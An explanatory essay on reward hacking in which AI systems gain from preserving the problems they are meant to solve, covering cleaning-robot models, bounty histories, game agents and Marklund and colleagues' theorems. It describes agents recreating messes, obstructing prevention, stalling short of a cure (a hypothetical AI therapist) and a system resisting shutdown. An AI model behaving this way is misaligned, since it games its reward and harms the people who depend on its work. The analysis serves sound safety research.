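# Whether AI systems have incentives to preserve the problems they are meant to solve

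## The question and the terms it needs

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which the system acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. People usually apply the method to a problem they want to eliminate, such as dirt on a floor, faults in a program or fraud in a payment network. The score may go up each time the system removes an instance of the problem, or only while there is no problem at all. These two ways of scoring do not always favour the same behaviour, and some ways of scoring give the system an incentive to preserve the problem it is meant to solve.

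The usual illustration is an office-cleaning robot. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as their running example of how machine-learning systems cause accidents, and remarked in passing that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". Four possible objectives for such a robot are enough to lay out the question.

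| Objective | What earns reward | What a floor earns that is clean and stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per solution | One point for each piece of dirt the robot removes | Nothing |
| Payment for progress | Points for each step towards a clean floor, such as sweeping dirt into a pile | Nothing |
| Payment for absence | One point for each moment without dirt on the floor | One point per moment |
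| Single payment for finishing | One sum, the first time the floor is clean | Nothing further |

Under three of these objectives, the robot earns no further reward once the floor is clean. That alone does not mean the robot gains from dirt. For example, it cannot earn the one-time reward again, however often it dirties the floor. But the outcome the designers most want may not be the one that gives the robot its highest score.

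### States, rewards and policies

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, where the dirt is and how full the robot's bin is. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as driving forward, sweeping, waiting or emptying the bin. After each action the state changes, partly by chance (people walk in with muddy shoes), and the robot receives a *reward*, the number it is trained to increase. A *Markov decision process* is a model that consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of getting from one state to the next. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

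Training aims at the total and not at any single reward. The *return* is the sum of all rewards over time, usually with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. A point earned ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return if γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0, only the present step counts, so a robot gains nothing by making dirt to sweep up later. An *optimal* policy is one with the highest return. Some researchers do not discount. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) rank policies by the average reward per step over an endless run, so a point in the distant future counts as much as a point today.

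Designers rarely have a number for what they want. The owner of the office wants a pleasant room at a reasonable price, but the robot's reward is a count from a sensor in its bin. That count is a *proxy reward*, which training uses in place of the reward the designers would use if they could write it down.

An *incentive to preserve the problem* exists when a policy that recreates, prolongs or fails to prevent the problem has a higher return than a policy that ends it, because the system gains from the problem's presence. The incentive is a property of the objective and the environment, so one could identify it before anyone builds the robot, but it does not determine what a trained robot will do. For example, a robot that never tipped out its bin during training may never have learned that doing so increases its return. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for personal AI assistants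 that run for long periods, uses the economic term "zero elasticity" for an incentive that does not enter the agent's decision, meaning that the agent's behaviour does not change with the incentive at all.

### Recreating, prolonging, failing to prevent

The crudest way to preserve a problem is to *recreate* it, as when a cleaning robot empties its bin onto the carpet and sweeps the carpet again. The robot can also *prolong* an existing problem by sweeping slowly or by pushing the same heap back and forth without picking it up. Finally, it can *fail to prevent* a problem, for example by continuing to collect leaves that blow in through an open window when it could close the window.

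All of these leave the office dirtier than it had to be, but some are easier to catch than others. A camera will record the robot emptying a bin onto a carpet. Slow sweeping looks suspicious only to someone who knows how fast the robot can sweep. The open window may not look suspicious at all, since the robot is doing exactly the work its owner bought it for, and doing it well.

A floor can also stay dirty for other reasons, which can easily be mistaken for an incentive to preserve dirt. One is the time cleaning takes. Suppose there is dust behind a heavy cupboard, and in the hour it takes to move the cupboard, the robot could clean three other rooms. The robot leaves the dust alone, but gains nothing from it. If the cupboard were light, this robot would clean behind it, while a robot with an incentive to preserve dirt would still leave some or bring some in.

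The other is incompetence, since a badly trained robot may spill half of what it collects. The check is to train the robot longer, because an incompetent robot will spill less, while one that gains from spilling will get better at it. Amodei and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, separating failures of learning from wrong objectives, which lead to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The check takes some care in practice, because a system can get better both at its task and at exploiting the task during the same training run.

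### Wanting a clean floor and wanting to clean

In ordinary speech, the objectives differ in what the robot wants. Here, saying that a robot wants something is shorthand for saying that getting it increases the robot's return and that training has pushed its policy in that direction.

Wanting a problem solved is therefore different from wanting to solve problems. A robot with payment for absence wants the floor clean, and sweeping is only a means to that. A robot with payment per solution wants to remove dirt, and a clean floor is a by-product that leaves it with nothing to remove. The other two objectives fit this distinction less neatly. The single payment rewards the result, but only once, and payment for progress rewards the means in the hope of getting the end.

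Philosophers and AI researchers call a goal *terminal* if it is wanted for its own sake and *instrumental* if it is wanted as a means to something else. Marklund and colleagues show how a system can come to treat an instrumental goal as terminal without any designer intending it. In their example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice looks the same either way, and common methods of learning a reward from human choices tend to assign the reward to the vegetables themselves. Similarly, an office owner who presses a "good" button whenever the robot is busy sweeping teaches it to value sweeping for its own sake.

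Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small confusion of this kind can do great damage. They construct a small environment in which the true reward is large but rarely available, while the system can stay at the step just before it indefinitely. If the proxy reward gives even slight credit to that step, the best policy under the proxy stays there forever and never collects the true reward, which is the worst possible result by that measure. The theorem covers only that environment, and they leave a more general one to future work.

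Whether an AI system has an incentive to preserve a problem depends on its objective. A system rewarded only for the absence of the problem has little reason to preserve it. If a cleaning robot loses a point for every moment the carpet is dirty, emptying its bin onto the carpet only lowers its score. But a robot that earns points for removing dirt could gain by emptying its bin and cleaning up the same dirt again. Designers have ordinary reasons to build the second kind of robot, because frequent rewards for intermediate steps make learning faster, and dirt in a bin is easier to verify than the absence of dirt from a whole building.

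### Institutions, rats and cobras

People suspected institutions of preserving the problems they are meant to solve before they suspected machines of it. Clay Shirky, a writer on technology and society, said in a talk that "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution". Press reports collected in *Institutions will try to preserve the problem* date the talk to March 2010. The following month, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, presented the remark as a principle in *The Shirky Principle*, a post on his blog, The Technium.

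Shirky writes that institutions "try" to preserve the problem, while Kelly makes the weaker claim that companies and industries "inadvertently perpetuate the problem" because they have become so dedicated to it. His example is the trade union, which began as an answer to bad management and, he argues, now helps keep management in place because companies feel they need managers to offset it. He offers no data for this opinion. Still, "inadvertently" is the more useful word for AI systems, since an incentive does not require a plan. Economists also model the commercial case, in which a seller earns more while the customer's problem lasts.

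Bounties on pests are closer to payment per solution, and one of them is well documented. The historian Michael Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he found it in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence, in a folder of daily totals of rats killed in Hanoi in 1902. The authorities feared that rats would bring plague from China. They paid about a penny for each rat's tail, because nobody at city hall wanted thousands of carcasses. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. Investigators then found rat farms in suburban villages, and later a black market that trafficked rats around northern Vietnam to get their tails to Hanoi. In a 2003 article quoted in Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle*, Vann wrote that the campaign had increased the rodent population. That increase is harder to establish than the existence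 of the farms, because the totals in his folder count only dead rats.

In the better-known story, the British government offers a bounty for dead cobras in Delhi, and people breed cobras to collect it. When the government cancels the bounty, the breeders release their stock, and Delhi ends up with more snakes than before. AI safety writers like this story, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) tells it as fact, along with one about a dog that pushed children into a river because people gave it steak for rescuing them. But The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the Delhi episode apocryphal, and the most thorough check available also weighs against it.

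That check is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, for which the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, searched newspapers and government papers of the period. The Madras Presidency, a province of British India, did begin paying two annas per venomous snake in 1872, and within a year it had paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money, but in the same passage doubted that anyone would need to, given how many wild snakes there were. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that breeding was "highly improbable". The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It campaigns against the term "cobra effect", so it is not neutral, and the lack of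 records doesn't prove that nobody bred snakes. But it also cites Sir Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the India Office who favoured bounties and still thought that breeding venomous snakes would never pay.

The naturalists of 1887 did report a milder practice, in which people who found snake eggs in the jungle kept them until they hatched, because the bounty was paid for venomous hatchlings but not for eggs. The naturalists thought this harmless and even worth encouraging. It is still a small, plausible case of failing to prevent, because the bounty gave collectors a reason to wait when they could have crushed the eggs.

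Edward Nicholson, an official who ran a trial bounty in Bangalore in 1873, also described the incentive at the time. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) recounts that when he paid 8 annas a cobra, villagers brought him as many as 20 at a time, and when he cut the rate to 3 annas, the supply dwindled. He concluded that a low reward would not noticeably reduce the cobra population. Under a high one, he predicted, people would fetch cobras from distant places and keep them "alive until required for the market", the expense would have no limit, and Bangalore would have nearly as many cobras as ever. He did not claim to have seen this happen. Hanoi is therefore the documented case of people breeding the pest, while the Delhi story is an anecdote.

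### Where the question falls within reward hacking

AI researchers call it *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, when a system gets a high proxy reward in a way its designers did not want. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes how Karl Sims tried to breed simulated creatures that could walk by rewarding forward motion. Early attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over. Hanoi's rat farmers understood the scheme they were exploiting, but selection or trial and error can find behavior that gets a high reward without any understanding.

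Lehman also distinguishes reward hacking from side effects, though both can come from a badly specified objective. A robot causes a side effect if it breaks a vase on its way across the room but still does its job. It is reward hacking if it makes new messes in order to clean them, which earns a high score without doing the job.

Preserving a problem is a kind of reward hacking that exploits the gap between rewarding solutions and wanting few problems. Rewarding a cleaning robot for each piece of dirt it removes works well enough as long as the robot can't affect how much dirt arrives, because each removal leaves the floor cleaner. Once the robot can make dirt or let it in, it can earn more reward without leaving the floor any cleaner. Other hacks exploit other gaps. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. A better sensor would help there,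 because the fault is in the measurement. It would not help with a robot that empties its bin onto the carpet and cleans up the same dirt again, because the count of dirt removed is already correct. Hanoi had both problems. If the French had paid for whole rat carcasses instead of tails, people would have had no reason to cut off tails and leave the rats alive, but they could still have farmed rats.

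## Payment per solution and the recreated problem

The idea of a cleaning robot that makes its own work goes back at least to 1995. In the "Intelligent Agents" chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) suggested judging a vacuuming agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that some clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. They added that the owner really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier.

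A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* gives the warning in the main text, with a different trick. The agent dumps its collected dirt on the floor, cleans it up and dumps it again. The suggested remedy is to award one point for each clean square at each time step, which rewards the absence of dirt.

Both versions are thought experiments without numbers. The agent won't always gain from the trick, since making a mess also takes effort. A small model gives the exact point at which the agent starts to gain from it.

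### When making a new mess pays

Suppose an office floor has two states, dirty and clean. When it is dirty, the robot can clean it or wait. Cleaning takes one step, earns a payment a and costs c (for electricity, say), so the reward for that step is a − c. When the floor is clean, the robot can wait or empty its bin, which costs k and leaves the floor dirty at the next step. Waiting earns nothing. For now, dirt comes only from the robot's bin, and a is larger than c, since otherwise the robot would never clean.

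A robot that waits forever on a clean floor has a return of 0. If it empties its bin once and cleans up, it loses k now and gains a − c one step later, which is worth γ(a − c) now. Recreating the problem therefore pays exactly when

γ(a − c) > k

After cleaning up, the robot is back on a clean floor and faces the same choice again. If making a mess and cleaning it up yields a net gain in reward, the optimal policy is to repeat the cycle forever. If it yields a net loss, the optimal policy is to clean a dirty floor once and then leave it alone.

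Two equations give the size of the gain. Let V(dirty) be the return of a robot that starts on a dirty floor and cycles forever, and V(clean) the return of the same robot starting on a clean one:

V(dirty) = (a − c) + γV(clean)

V(clean) = −k + γV(dirty)

Putting the second into the first gives

V(dirty) = (a − c − γk) / (1 − γ²)

With a = 10, c = 1, k = 2 and γ = 0.9, cycling returns 7.2 / 0.19, or about 37.9, while cleaning once and stopping returns 9. The robot gets about four times as much reward for a floor that is dirty half the time. The margin is wide because γ(a − c) is 8.1 and k is 2. Without discounting, under the average reward per step that Marklund and colleagues use, cycling earns 3.5 per step and stopping earns 0.

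The same inequality limits the payment, because recreating the problem is worthwhile when a is above c + k/γ, which is about 3.2 here. A payment between 1 and 3.2 would make cleaning worthwhile but not making new messes. Edward Nicholson thought the cobra bounty in Bangalore was useless at a low rate and open to abuse at a high one, which suggests that such a range can be hard to hit. Sir Joseph Fayrer's opinion that breeding venomous snakes would never pay amounts to a claim that k was too high.

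A designer has to know k to use the range, and k can fall after the designer has set the payment. For example, k falls if a robot discovers that it can make dirt by knocking over a plant pot in passing, which is easier than emptying its bin. As k approaches zero, the range disappears, and any payment high enough to make the robot clean also makes it worthwhile to dirty the floor.

### Problems that arrive by themselves

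Real offices get dirty without a robot's help. Suppose the robot can no longer empty its bin, but a clean floor becomes dirty with probability p at each step because people walk in with muddy shoes. The robot still does best to clean every mess at once, since waiting only postpones its payments. The equation for the dirty floor stays the same, and the one for the clean floor becomes

V(clean) = γ[pV(dirty) + (1 − p)V(clean)]

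Solving the pair gives

V(clean) = γp(a − c) / [(1 − γ)(1 + γp)]

This rises with p all the way from 0 to 1. With the same numbers as before (a = 10, c = 1, γ = 0.9), the returns are:

| Chance per step that a clean floor gets dirty (p) | Return starting from a clean floor | Return starting from a dirty floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| 0.2 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
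| 1 | 42.6 | 47.4 |

Suppose a doormat cuts p from 0.2 to 0.1. The owner would welcome it, but it lowers the robot's return from a clean floor from 13.7 to 7.4. The robot would not lay the mat even if doing so carried no penalty. If someone else had laid it, the robot would gain from removing it even at a penalty of up to about 6.3 points. The robot therefore has an incentive both to neglect prevention and to obstruct it, and obstructing it can be worth almost as much as a whole cleaning job.

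A supervisor who records how long dirt stays on the floor would miss this, because the robot's response time is perfect with or without the mat. To notice it, the supervisor would have to count how often the floor gets dirty and know roughly how often it should.

If the robot gets its bin back, it has two sources of dirt, and emptying the bin is worth the cost only when

γ(1 − p)(a − c) / (1 + γp) > k

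When p is 0, this condition reduces to the earlier threshold. In the example, it holds until p reaches about 0.62. Above that, enough dirt arrives on its own that the robot does better to wait for it than to lose 2 points making some. A robot that never empties its bin in a busy entrance hall may therefore start doing so in a quiet archive, with the same policy and the same objective. A test in a building with plenty of dirt would not reveal the incentive.

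Blocking the crude way of preserving the problem can also create an incentive for the subtler one. As long as p is below 0.62 and the robot can empty its bin, its return from a clean floor is 32.1 whatever p is, because it never waits for shoes to bring in dirt. A doormat therefore doesn't reduce its reward unless the bin is locked.

### What the result depends on

The robot has a reason to recreate the problem only if it can collect the reward repeatedly, can influence whether the problem returns, plans over a long enough horizon, and is not penalized for bringing the problem back. Removing any one of these conditions stops the robot in the example from making messes, although some of the changes have drawbacks of their own.

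If the robot can collect the payment only once, emptying the bin costs 2 points and earns nothing, so the robot cleans the floor and stops. It also has no reason to clean the floor after the next person with muddy shoes. A compromise is to reduce the payment each time, for example from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The robot then makes exactly one extra mess, because the second cleaning is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 when it empties the bin, which is more than the 2 points it costs to empty the bin. The third would be worth only 1.35.

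An owner could also refuse to reward an agent twice for the same dirt. *The Vacuum World*, a simulation on a University of Washington course site, does this, perhaps by accident. According to its description, an agent gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, minus 1 for each step and 1,000 if it doesn't return home. But the program calculates the points for dirt by counting the pieces inside the agent at the end. An agent that dumped a piece and vacuumed it up again would have the same count and a few wasted steps. This scoring method defeats the trick in the later edition of the textbook but not the trick in the original edition, because an agent that carried in fresh dirt each morning would still end the day with more pieces inside it.

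How often a system can collect a reward can matter more than the reward's size. In the environment that Marklund and colleagues construct, a mistaken reward as small as one-twentieth of the real one can keep the system from its real goal.

The assumption that an agent can affect whether a problem returns is the easiest to remove in theory. The simplest vacuum world in *Intelligent Agents* has two squares, clean squares stay clean, and the agent can only move left, move right or suck. Rewarding the agent for each piece of dirt it removes would be harmless there, because it cannot make dirt and no new dirt arrives for it to let in. The assumption is harder to remove for systems that do more varied work. A program that repairs software can usually also introduce faults, since both involve editing the same files, and a language model rewarded for improving an answer also writes the first draft,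 which it could make worse than necessary. Removing an agent's means of recreating a problem also has to include removing its means of letting the problem return, such as a cleaning robot's ability to leave the doormat in the cupboard.

The horizon can be quite short. In the example, the robot stops making messes only when γ is below 2/9, or about 0.22, which means that it values a point at the next step at less than a quarter of a point now. What counts is the delay between making the mess and earning the payment. If that delay is d steps, the condition becomes

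γᵈ(a − c) > k

The robot will still make a mess when the reward for cleaning it up is 14 steps away if γ is 0.9, or 149 steps away if γ is 0.99. If the run has a fixed end, the robot stops making messes once there is no longer time to clean them up, but the ending doesn't affect its behavior before then.

Shortening the horizon also discourages useful work. Suppose the robot loses 2 points by moving a cupboard and earns a net 9 some steps later for cleaning up the dust behind it. This job has the same figures as making a mess and cleaning it up, so it is worth doing under the same inequality. Lowering γ enough to make the mess unprofitable therefore makes this job unprofitable too.

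The remaining option is to charge the robot for recreating the problem. If the owner deducts a fine f each time the robot empties its bin onto the floor, recreating the problem costs the robot k + f and is no longer worthwhile once f exceeds 6.1. If the owner always noticed, taking back the original payment of 10 would be more than enough. If the owner catches only some of the messes, the expected fine must exceed 6.1, so a fine of 10 works only when the owner catches more than 61% of them. A larger fine can make up for worse detection, but it also punishes the robot heavily for any mess that the owner blames on it by mistake.

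A fine for the robot's own messes leaves the doormat problem as it was, because the robot doesn't cause the muddy shoes. The owner could instead deduct f whenever a clean floor becomes dirty, whoever is responsible. The return from a clean floor is then

V(clean) = p[γ(a − c) − f] / [(1 − γ)(1 + γp)]

When f is above 8.1, this is negative and falls as p rises, so the robot gains from laying the mat. The owner no longer has to work out who made the mess, only whether there is one. The same is true of a charge for every moment the problem is present.

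### The bicycle and the boat

Two trained systems come close to the vacuum cleaner's trick, though neither of them recreated a problem that it had solved.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Because a beginner is unlikely to reach a distant goal by accident, the researchers gave the rider extra rewards for heading towards it, a technique called reward shaping. The rider learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward again on each lap.

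A lap ends where it began, so it can earn reward overall only if riding away from the goal loses less reward than riding towards it gains. Riding away recreated, with little loss of reward, the distance that the rider was rewarded for covering, much like emptying a bin and sweeping up the same dirt. But the looping rider never solved the problem that Randløv and Alstrøm cared about, which was getting to the goal. It repeated a subgoal by undoing its own progress. They did eventually get the rider to its goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that don't come from changes in a fixed score for each state.

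The better-known case is the boat race in Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

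Circling scored more than any boat could get by completing the course normally, so the behavior was not a failure of learning. Further training on the same score would have given the agent no reason to finish the race.

The boat did less than the bicycle rider to bring back its source of reward. The targets reappeared by themselves, so the agent only had to stay where they came back fastest. The closest match in the office is a robot that parks beside the muddiest door and ignores the rest of the building. The targets were also never a problem that anyone wanted solved. Like the rider, the boat repeated a subgoal at the expense of the task. Its case supports the claim that trained systems will find a repeatable reward and stay with it, but it is not evidence that they will make a mess in order to clean it up.

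Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, meaning one added to speed up learning, that had changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. The targets did have that effect, but they were part of the game's own scoring and OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI had included the game in a benchmark on the assumption that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

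## Payment for partial progress and the unfinished solution

A system that earns reward for partial progress can stop just short of finishing and keep collecting reward, which is simpler than undoing its own work to recreate the problem. The bicycle rider and the boat had to keep moving to earn their extra rewards. But if a robot earns reward for as long as a situation lasts, such as the dirt being in a pile, it can leave the pile there and do nothing more.

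### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues constructed a small environment with three states. In the *common state*, where the reward is 0, the system can stay or try to move on, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move, and moving always takes it to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M. It then returns to the common state, whatever it does.

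A repair service has roughly this structure. It waits for a machine to break down, takes it apart at some cost, and earns its fee when the machine runs again. The best policy is to move on at every opportunity. A full cycle then takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 at every step, like a repair service that takes a machine apart and never puts it back together.

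Suppose M is 20, and the proxy reward is correct except that it gives 1 at the instrumental goal when it should give −1. The average rewards per step are:

| Policy | Proxy reward, ε = 1/50 | True reward, ε = 1/50 | Proxy reward, ε = 1/15 | True reward, ε = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With ε at 1/50, a cycle takes 52 steps and earns a proxy reward of 21, or about 0.40 per step. Staying earns 1 per step, so the policy that maximizes the proxy reward is the worst one in reality. With ε at 1/15, a cycle takes 17 steps and finishing earns 1.24 per step, more than staying, so the same mistake in the reward does no harm.

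The exact condition is simple. If x is the proxy reward at the instrumental goal, staying there is optimal when

x > εM / (1 + ε)

For x = 1 and M = 20, this holds when ε is below 1/19. The result depends on both the size of the mistake and how rarely the system can get back to the terminal goal. The mistaken reward must exceed 1.25 when ε = 1/15, but only 0.39 when ε = 1/50.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a lasting solution, because the longer a solution lasts, the smaller ε is, and the smaller the mistake needed to make leaving the solution unfinished worthwhile. Unlike the office robot, which had a reason to make dirt arrive more often, this system has a reason to keep its current problem because new ones are rare.

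The system also has to look quite far ahead for staying to be optimal. If rewards are discounted instead of averaged per step, staying is optimal in the example with ε = 1/50 only when γ is above about 0.968. Below that, 20 points at the next step are worth more than a long series of single points. The robot in the earlier example emptied its bin onto the floor at any γ above 0.22, so shortening the horizon works much better against the unfinished solution than against the recreated problem.

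### Why a small mistake is enough

Marklund and colleagues trace the misplaced reward of 1 to the same confusion of means with ends as in the case of Alice's vegetables. They measure what a state leads to by its *value*, written V\*, which is the sum of all future rewards from that state under the best policy, after subtracting the policy's average reward from each. Only differences in value matter, so the common state's value can be set to 0. With M = 20 and ε = 1/50, the instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states but a value of 18.27, close to the terminal goal's 19.63.

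A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

Here r is the true reward, and c and k allow for a change of scale and a constant shift, which don't affect which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation. The proxy is the true reward when β is 0 and pure value when β is 1. The proxy in the example, with its 1 at the instrumental goal, has a β of about 0.10, and staying becomes optimal when β reaches about 0.07. With ε at 1/15, that threshold rises to about 0.13, and the same proxy falls just short of it.

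By Theorem 1, any degree of conflation, however small, is unsafe in some version of this environment. For any minimum set on β, however low, every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The proof compares the rates of reward from staying at the instrumental goal and from finishing the task. The instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal, so its value is almost M. Mixing in a share β of value therefore adds roughly βM to its reward, which a system that stays collects at every step. A system that finishes collects M only about once every 1/ε steps, or about εM per step. Staying yields more reward when β exceeds ε by enough to offset the penalty of 1, which hardly matters once M is large. The proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², so for a β of 0.1, M must be above 900. The example has the same outcome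 with an M of 20, which suggests that these bounds are far from tight.

Marklund and colleagues expect the effect wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and some other state is easy to occupy and has high value but low reward. They concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real learned rewards exactly.

### How comparisons teach the mistake

Designers can make this mistake when they write rewards by hand, but they can also train it into a system. In a common method of learning rewards, a person looks at two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm then looks for the rewards that best explain these choices, on the assumption that people compare the total reward in each clip.

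People also look ahead. A chess player comparing two positions will prefer the one that leads to a win, even though neither game has been won yet. In Marklund and colleagues' model, a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state it ends in.

Two one-step clips both start in the common state, but only one reaches the instrumental goal. The person prefers that clip because it ends in a state whose value is 18.27 higher. The algorithm does not account for anticipation, so it assigns the instrumental goal itself a reward 18.27 higher than the common state's. Theorem 2 extends this result to any environment with a finite number of states and actions, showing that the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, which corresponds to β = 1.

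Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state example. The optimal policy now stays at the instrumental goal for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.02 when ε is 1/50. Returning more often no longer helps. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, where the earlier proxy was harmless, staying earns about 16.8 per step under the learned reward, while finishing earns 2.1.

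The theorems assume that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons, each between two single steps from the same state, and that together these comparisons link all the states. They also assume that people choose exactly as the model describes and know the value of every state under the best policy. With longer clips, the rewards inside the clip count for more, and the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues write that severe misalignment follows in this case too, but they prove it only for single steps.

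The assumption about value is the most doubtful one for a system that never finishes. The instrumental goal is worth 18.27 only if the system goes on to reach the terminal goal. Someone who has watched it stand still for an hour has little reason to expect it to do so, and may well start to prefer clips of anything else. The theorems describe a reward that an algorithm learns once, from people who trust the system to carry on sensibly.

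People's choices may also express something other than value. Bradley Knox and colleagues studied learned rewards that reflect an action's *advantage*, which is how good it is compared with the best action available. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −1.37, so this reward would penalise every step of stalling. Marklund and colleagues report that the best policy stays the best when the learned reward equals the advantage exactly, but that agents trained on approximations did poorly in a set of test tasks.

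### The ladder and the window

The closest examples in trained systems are from 2018. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without giving them the score. The agents started from recordings of expert play, and a neural network learned a reward from comparisons of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. A full run used 6,800 comparisons.

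In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key it needs to complete the level. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. Marklund and colleagues point out that the game ends when the level is completed, so the agent can collect the final reward only once but can stay on the top rung indefinitely.

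In Private Eye, an agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think near misses also earned learned reward, an error they treat as different from conflation.

Both agents left a task unfinished because they kept earning reward for an earlier stage. This supports the claim that rewarding partial progress can lead to unfinished work, but it is weaker evidence about where such a reward comes from. In most of the runs, a program compared the clips using the game's true score, and such a program doesn't anticipate anything. A simpler explanation may be that comparing whole clips doesn't show which of the 25 steps earned the points, so the network could have assigned reward to the ladder as well as to what came after it.

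The reward hacking persisted only when Ibarz and colleagues froze the learned reward and stopped adding comparisons; otherwise, new comparisons corrected it. An agent standing on a ladder is easy to recognise as a failure, even in a clip of under two seconds.

### The AI therapist

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which the failure would be harder to see. An AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. In exposure therapy, the patient faces a thought that triggers the compulsion and resists acting on it, perhaps for a minute at first and longer as treatment goes on. Suppose the therapist's reward comes from comparisons between transcripts of professional sessions. The therapist will probably earn reward when a patient abstains for a short period, since this is a normal step towards a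 cure. But a cured patient leaves, and the reward stops. The policy with the highest return may therefore be to keep having the patient abstain for a minute without ever moving on to longer periods.

This can happen only if the learned reward is as high for the twentieth one-minute exercise as for the first. That is likely if the reward model scores each session separately, because the twentieth session looks like competent early treatment. It is much less likely if the model scores the whole course of therapy, because twenty repetitions of the same exercise look like failure.

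Training also has to link a cure in one session to the rewards the therapist then misses in later ones. If developers train the therapist on separate conversations and score each by itself, losing the patient doesn't lower its score. It might still learn to favour one-minute exercises because they reliably score well, but this would be an ordinary flaw in the reward, not an incentive to keep the patient ill. That incentive would arise only if the therapist practised on real or simulated patients who come back if they are ill and leave if they are well, so comparing transcripts isn't enough to create it.

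A patient's departure must also reduce the system's future reward. In the three-state example, the common state can stand for the wait for a new patient. If the waiting list is full, ε is 1, and stalling earns more reward than curing only if the reward for partial progress is more than half the reward for a cure.

Patients can give up, too. Suppose that a stalled patient stays for D sessions on average and then quits, with the other numbers as before (M = 20, ε = 1/50 and a proxy reward of 1 for partial progress). Stalling now earns D points every 50 + D steps, and it beats curing the patient when

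D / (50 + D) > 21/52

which means a D of about 34 or more. A patient who would put up with 34 sessions without progress is conceivable, particularly if each session feels productive, but most of the incentive disappears if patients lose patience sooner.

Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-intentioned provider would fix the problem after seeing it, but they worry that the therapist would then settle on another intermediate goal that needed its own fix. Whether a provider sees the problem depends on what it measures. Ratings of individual sessions would look good throughout. A record of how long each patient can abstain would show within weeks that patients weren't improving, and so would a comparison with patients of human therapists. The provider would also need a reason to look, which depends partly on how it earns money.

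In the third illustration, the goal is the system's own shutdown instead of a cure. A system that earns reward for steps towards being switched off has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

### Paying once or at every step

The three-state example suggests a simple fix, which is to give the proxy's 1 point on arrival at the instrumental goal and nothing for remaining there. Staying then earns nothing in the long run, while finishing still earns 0.40 per step when ε is 1/50, so the best policy under the proxy is again the best policy in reality.

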